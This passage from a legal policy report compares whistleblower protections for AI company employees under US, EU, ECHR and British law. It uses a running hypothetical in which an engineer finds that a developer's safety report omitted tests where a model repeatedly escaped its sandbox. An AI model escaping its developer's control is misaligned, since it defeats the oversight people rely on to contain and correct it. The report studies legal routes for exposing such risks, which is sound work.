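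This immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover a danger that is entirely legal. It does not excuse breaking into files that the employee had no right to open. It also protects only against liability for disclosing a secret, so an employee has to rely on the whistleblower laws for protection against dismissal.

The employee may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or whether he meant to use them only to report wrongdoing. Immunity is much easier to prove for an employee who gives a lawyer a few relevant pages than for one who hands over everything within reach.

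### Telling colleagues

Federal labour law gives most private employees the right to act together to improve their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. This right can protect a group letter that asks for a safe way to report problems, because the risk of retaliation is a working condition. Managers and supervisors do not have this right, so it would not protect a head of safety who signed the letter.

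It is much less clear that the right covers concerns about the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, held that the call was unprotected because it concerned the patients' welfare and not the nurses' own working conditions. A petition to slow down AI development might fail for the same reason. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may help people who sign such a petition, but neither law allows them to publish trade secrets.

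### Telling a journalist or a private safety group

American law gives private-sector employees almost no protection for taking a company's secrets to the press or to a private group, as Bullock pointed out after the OpenAI dismissals. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, so it does not stop a private company from dismissing someone for what they say. A newspaper may have a right to publish what a source gives it, but that right does not protect the source from a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

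*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to take that risk. Wylie told journalists how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed. The public value of such a disclosure may make a company reluctant to sue, but it is not a dependable legal defence.

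Federal employees have more freedom to talk to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some overnight flights. The law protected disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and did not require him to make them to an official. Congress could give AI employees a similar right, but the main bill before it would not.

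### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country. The text published by the U.S. Senate would protect them for reporting:

- a violation of federal law in developing or using AI
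- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the bill, whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a person in the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not list journalists or private groups. It also protects only "lawful" acts, which could exclude someone who broke the law to obtain the evidence.

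An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not made a final decision after 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, with double back pay and damages. The company could not use a contract to take away these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* judged the bill better than SB 53 because it protects more people and a wider range of disclosures. The most important difference is that an employee would not have to foresee 50 casualties. Four omissions would still matter a good deal at an AI company, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*:

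- **Equity.** The bill does not say whether back pay includes shares, which make up roughly half of an Anthropic engineer's reported pay.
- **Confidentiality agreements.** It makes them unenforceable against a whistleblower but, unlike the SEC's rule, does not forbid companies to impose them. They can still deter people who do not know their rights.
- **Outside evaluators.** It defines an employer as somebody who pays the person, so an evaluator's staff have no claim against the developer whose model they test.
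- **Visas.** It does not mention immigration status, although many researchers could lose their right to stay in the country along with their job.

They also object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and a company could call almost any response appropriate. This is a serious flaw, because protection would depend on how managers are dealing with a risk, which an engineer often cannot see.

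Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026. In June, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the Senate and House versions only as introduced. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

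Newer bills would change what there is to report and who could investigate it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

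Other proposals would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also do this. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition supported Grassley's bill but rejected any deal to pass it in exchange for such an override, because employees would then have fewer violations to report. This argument is strong in California, where section 1102.5 protects only reports of lawbreaking. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duties without replacing them, a misleading safety report might no longer break any law specific to AI.

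### What unprotected people risk

An employee who leaks without legal protection can expect to lose their job. The company can also sue for breach of contract and ask a court to forbid further disclosures. If the leak contained trade secrets, the company can claim its losses and any profit made from the secrets, plus up to twice that amount if the employee acted wilfully and maliciously.

The law may protect a covert informant's reports to the attorney general, but it usually does not protect the same reports to a private group, and the company can dismiss the informant for those. Employees also owe their employer a duty of loyalty, and informing for an outside group can breach it even if they do their ordinary work well.

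The best-known case on planted insiders is *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), about the two television producers who took supermarket jobs to film how staff handled meat. A jury awarded Food Lion more than $5.5 million in punitive damages for fraud, and the trial judge cut the award to $315,000. The appeals court threw out the fraud claim because Food Lion had hired the producers at will, so it could not reasonably have relied on them to stay for any particular time, and it had lost nothing by training them.

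The court upheld the claims for disloyalty and trespass, with damages of one dollar each. The producers had been working for ABC against Food Lion's interests, and their secret filming went beyond what Food Lion had agreed to when it let them in. Food Lion could not recover damages for the sales it lost after the broadcast, because it had not met the stricter requirements for a libel claim. North Carolina's highest court later declined to recognise disloyalty as a separate claim against ordinary employees, which weakens the ruling on that point.

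The two-dollar award is a poor guide to the risk at an AI company. The producers filmed bad food handling, which was not a trade secret. Someone planted at an AI developer would sign a confidentiality agreement and see very valuable information. Trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, so the company could have a claim before the insider passed anything on. A lie on the job application would give the company a separate reason to dismiss the insider if they later made a protected report.

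Insiders are most likely to be prosecuted when they take technology for a competitor or a foreign government. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each count of espionage and 10 years for each count of theft.

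Ding was not a whistleblower, and the difference matters under the theft law because prosecutors must prove that the person meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. An engineer who tells a reporter that a model escaped its sandbox would seldom have that aim, but one who gives a rival the training method for safety reasons might. A company suing for damages does not have to prove this intent.

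Obstruction can be a crime even if nobody outside the company learns anything. Federal law forbids intentionally damaging a computer system without authorisation, and having a legitimate login is no defence. In 2025 a court in Ohio sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison for sabotaging his employer's network. An employee who only works slowly does not commit this crime, but can be dismissed, and none of the whistleblower laws would protect them.

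### Should private recipients stay unprotected?

The best legal argument for protecting disclosures to private experts is that officials may not understand what they receive. The Institute for Law and AI warned that both California's attorney general and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, need specialised expertise. The office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee could report a real danger and keep their job without anyone acting on the report.

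Telling a private evaluator would solve only part of the problem. The evaluator might recognise the danger quickly, but it could not demand the rest of the company's records or stop a release, and it cannot give itself the legal power to do so. Officials who lack the expertise to recognise the danger can hire experts.

Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure in three situations: when the employee has reported through other channels and got no adequate response in a reasonable time, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Disclosures of classified information would not be protected. The first two conditions are sensible, because a court can check them against dates, reports and test results. The third is riskier, because someone who distrusts both the company and the government will easily conclude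 that reporting is futile, and a court would have trouble deciding whether that belief was reasonable.

A narrower reform would protect people who take confidential evidence to a regulator-approved expert who has agreed to keep it secret. The expert could tell officials what the evidence means and which records to demand. Until such a law exists, employees can sometimes get technical advice without revealing confidential information. AIWI's Third Opinion service, for example, lets them put anonymous questions to independent experts.

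Evaluators' own staff need protection too. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, and the need is growing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Many more people will then see evidence of danger while working for someone other than the developer. If they report it to officials, neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would stop the developer from cutting off their access.

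### The omitted test, recipient by recipient

If the engineer works in California for a large frontier developer, their legal protection depends mostly on whether leaving out the sandbox test broke SB 53. The law requires the company to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own framework and the results of those assessments, though it doesn't have to publish every test. Because the law lists a model escaping its developer's control as one of the dangers, leaving out repeated escapes could breach this duty and make the published report misleading.

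The company has a defence to the charge of misleading the public if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, as it might be if colleagues had found a fault in the test. The engineer does not need to disprove this defence before reporting, but does need reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The logs, together with a report that mentions only passed tests, may be enough. Asking the editors first would also help the engineer legally, because an evasive answer would add to the evidence.

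| Recipient | Is the engineer protected? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or the internal channel | Probably | A colleague with no authority over the engineer or the problem does not count |
| California's attorney general | Probably | If no law was broken, the engineer must be a covered employee and the danger catastrophic |
| The SEC | Only if the omission may have misled investors | A danger to the public is not enough |
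| A member of Congress | Uncertain | Protection depends on investor fraud, a government contract or a formal inquiry |
| The engineer's own lawyer | Largely | The trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law |
| An evaluator the company invited | Only within the company's permission | No law clearly protects answers that go beyond it |
| A journalist | Almost certainly not | Dismissal and a lawsuit are both possible |
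| A private safety group | Almost certainly not | The group's expertise makes no legal difference |

The engineer's position is weaker if the company keeps the model for its own use and publishes no safety report. The company must still send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the summaries omit the sandbox escapes, the engineer can report a suspected violation. If they describe the escapes accurately and the company continues anyway, the engineer must rely on SB 53's protection for reporting dangers. A few escapes in a test would not be enough to qualify for that protection without evidence that the model could do enormous damage outside the sandbox.

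## What European and British law protects

An engineer who finds the same missing test while working in Dublin or London has some rights that a colleague in California lacks. In Dublin, these come mainly from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, so the engineer in Dublin would rely on Irish law. Member states may protect whistleblowers more than the directive requires, but not less.

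By July 2025 every member state had passed such a law, according to an overview by Koivula and Koch. In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several states needed to improve their laws' protection against retaliation or the range of subjects covered.

### Who can report, and about what

The directive covers many more people than California's SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, former staff and people who learned of a breach while applying for a job. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

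The directive can also protect outside evaluators. It covers people who report a breach at another organisation they deal with through their work, and it counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. If a European evaluator's employee reported a developer and the developer ended the evaluator's contract, the directive could give them a claim that neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would. The claim would be weaker if the evaluator had no contract and worked only by invitation.

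The report must concern EU law in one of the listed areas, which include product safety, consumer protection and data security. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but does not have to be right. They can report a breach that is very likely to happen, an attempt to conceal one, or conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. A company that relabelled a failed test as "exploratory" to keep it out of a compulsory report might fall into the last group. The directive does not cover a danger that breaches neither the letter nor the purpose of any EU rule.

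### From the company to the public

Companies with 50 or more workers must provide an internal channel for reports and put an impartial person or department in charge of following them up. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and three more months to tell the employee what they are doing about it.

Employees may go straight to the national authority without reporting internally first, though member states must encourage internal reporting where it would work and carries no risk of retaliation. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

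The directive protects a public disclosure in two situations:

- The employee has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline. A report to the company alone is not enough.
- The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. They may also go public at once if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because it is colluding with the company or because someone may destroy the evidence, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation.

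An AI company may release another model during the three months that the authority can take to reply. If the company plans to publish the model's weights on Friday, the engineer would have to rely on the exception for irreversible damage. That exception would be harder to invoke for a model that the company could withdraw.

The directive protects reports to authorities and, under these conditions, disclosures to the public. A confidential message to one expert at a private safety group is neither, so the engineer could have more protection for going public than for telling that expert.

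### Trade secrets and the burden of proof

An employee who follows these rules is not liable for revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. This applies even to public disclosures, whereas the American immunity covers only disclosures to lawyers and government officials. The necessity requirement still protects most of what a developer wants to hide, such as its training methods. An authority that receives trade secrets may use them only to follow up the report.

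The employee is also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as breaking into a computer system. No contract or company policy can take these rights away.

Under the directive, an employee who claims retaliation has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the employer was retaliating, and the employer must prove that it had good reasons for what it did. This presumption has no time limit, unlike California's 90-day presumption.

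### Article 87 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes specific duties whose breach employees can report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. Article 87, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act.

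Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports the Commission's position that, until then, the directive would not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. They would have to show that the problem also fell under an older category, such as product safety.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change Article 87. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and makes no exception for the whistleblower provision. Member states may take longer to put it into practice. Koivula and Koch noted that Ireland, where several American developers have European offices,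 had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, according to the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The engineer could still report that a forthcoming release is very likely to break the rules. But Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the law protects warnings about a model that the company only ever uses internally.

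### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send documents anonymously in any official EU language. The office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

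Pingen reports that the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and cannot pass on anything that identifies a whistleblower without that person's consent. AIWI, which had advised on the channel's policies, praised these commitments but said it could not verify how they worked in practice.

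The office has had power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus also strengthened its powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The office can demand information about these products, order the company to keep relevant data and documents, and impose daily penalties if it refuses. An early report to the office could therefore save test logs that SB 53 does not require the company to keep. But the office can inspect only premises inside the EU, so it could not inspect a laboratory in San Francisco.

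### Whether an employee in California can rely on this

An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's reporting tool, because the AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the directive's ban on retaliation protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. The AI Office offers an engineer with an ordinary California contract anonymity and confidentiality, but the engineer has no claim under the directive if the company finds out and dismisses them.

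American law does little to fill the gap. The federal immunity for trade secrets does not extend to disclosures to European officials. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports of breaches of American law, so a report about only the AI Act would probably not qualify. The engineer would be safer reporting the same facts to California's attorney general as well. AIWI notes that SEC protection may also be available but requires a separate procedure.

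### Guja, Halet and conduct that breaks no law

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg goes further than the directive because it can protect people who reveal lawful conduct. It hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which include Britain and every EU country. It bases its whistleblowing rules on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to freedom of expression.

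Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper letters suggesting that the deputy speaker of parliament had tried to protect police officers who were facing charges. According to 5RB's *Guja v Moldova*, the office dismissed him because the letters were secret and he had not consulted other departments. In European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the judges found that the dismissal violated his rights. They asked six questions, which the Court still uses:

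- Did the employee have another effective channel?
- Was the information authentic?
- Did the employee act in good faith?
- How much public interest did the information have?
- How much harm did the disclosure do?
- How severe was the punishment?

The letters in *Guja* pointed to improper pressure on prosecutors. Raphaël Halet's case was harder, because he revealed tax arrangements that nobody had shown to be illegal. He worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist confidential documents about its multinational clients. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, reasoning that the documents contained nothing "essential, new and unknown". A smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that test in 2021, according to Media Defence, but the Court's Grand Chamber overturned the panel's decision in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

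The Grand Chamber took a broader view of the public interest, which it said can cover illegal conduct, conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and matters that the public is seriously debating. The case for disclosure is strongest for illegal conduct and weakest for matters of debate. Information can also help a debate that has already begun, so Halet's documents did not have to reveal something entirely new.

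The Luxembourg courts had considered only the damage to PwC, but the Grand Chamber also counted the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's clients. It still decided that the public interest outweighed these harms. In another case, counting all of them could lead a court to rule against the whistleblower. The six questions have no fixed order or ranking, as EU Law Analysis (2023) explains, so a strong answer to one can make up for a weaker answer to another.

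Suppose the engineer works in Europe and the managers lawfully accept the risk of sandbox escapes in a model kept for internal use. Complaining to them again would achieve little, and a regulator may have no grounds to act, so the press could be the only effective channel. The logs are authentic, and the engineer wants no reward. Whether companies can control their models is plainly a matter of public debate, and repeated escapes are evidence in that debate. If the company dismissed the engineer for describing the escapes in a few sentences, the engineer would have a reasonable case. Publishing the training method, however, would almost certainly do more harm than good.

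This is the closest existing law comes to the general right to warn requested in the 2024 open letter, but it is hard to rely on. The employee must have checked the information carefully, and JD Supra describes the test as a "high bar" for workers, stricter in some respects than the directive. The Court also judges whether national courts struck a fair balance, so the employee normally has to go through them first. Halet passed on his documents in 2012 and did not win until 2023.

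### Britain's graded system

The Whistleblower Directive does not apply in Britain, which left the EU before member states had to adopt it. The main British law is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem. These include crimes, breaches of a legal duty, danger to anybody's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these. A danger to health or safety does not have to be illegal. The problem can also occur abroad and be covered by foreign law, so an engineer in London could report that their company's California headquarters had broken SB 53.

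The conditions become stricter as the recipient gets further from the employer.

| Recipient | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| The employer or the worker's own lawyer | Nothing further |
| A regulator on an official list | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit |
| Anyone else, including a journalist or safety group | A reasonable belief that it is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances. The worker must also have told the employer or a listed regulator already, or reasonably fear retaliation, or fear a cover-up where no listed regulator is responsible |
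| Anyone else, if the problem is exceptionally serious | The same belief, motive and reasonableness, but no earlier report or fear of retaliation |

Under the rules in the last two rows, a worker can tell a private safety group in confidence and stay protected, if choosing that group was reasonable. Neither American law nor the directive clearly offers this protection. A tribunal would consider who received the information and how serious the danger was. Choosing a group with technical expertise and good security would be much easier to defend than choosing a friend or a rival developer.

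The legal test is whether someone's safety is "likely" to be endangered, and a British appeal tribunal has read "likely" in this law as more probable than not. An AI engineer who warns of a grave but improbable disaster might struggle to meet that standard. The engineer could argue that exposure to the risk is itself a danger, but nobody seems to have tested this argument for an AI model. The official list is also poorly suited to AI staff. In 2025 it included regulators for workplace safety and data protection, but not the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

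Recent reform has not changed the grades. From April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 adds sexual harassment to the problems workers can report. Campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but none of the bills to create one had passed by the end of 2025.

### The omitted test in Europe and Britain

The table assumes that the engineer works where the relevant law applies, has good evidence and reveals no more technical detail than necessary for the warning.

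| Disclosure | EU directive | Article 10 | British Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a regulator, about a misleading safety report | Yes, if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Probably | Yes, if a listed regulator is responsible |
| To a newspaper, after the regulator missed its deadline | Yes, on the same condition | Probably | Probably |
| To a newspaper immediately, because the company is about to publish a dangerous model's weights | Probably, if the release would breach the AI Act | Probably | Probably |
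| To a private safety group, in confidence | No clear protection | Possibly | Possibly |
| To a newspaper, about a lawful danger from a model used only inside the company | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly, if the model is likely to endanger someone |

American law would almost certainly protect none of the last four disclosures. The difference is clearest in the second and third rows, where the engineer suspects a breach and either has given officials time to act or faces an emergency. In California, the company could fire the engineer for talking to the newspaper even if the attorney general had ignored the report for a year.

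The comparison is less one-sided when the company has broken no law. SB 53 still lets covered employees report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but the directive does not. An engineer in Dublin worried about an internal model might therefore have weaker statutory protection for telling a regulator than a colleague in San Francisco, and would have to rely on Article 10.
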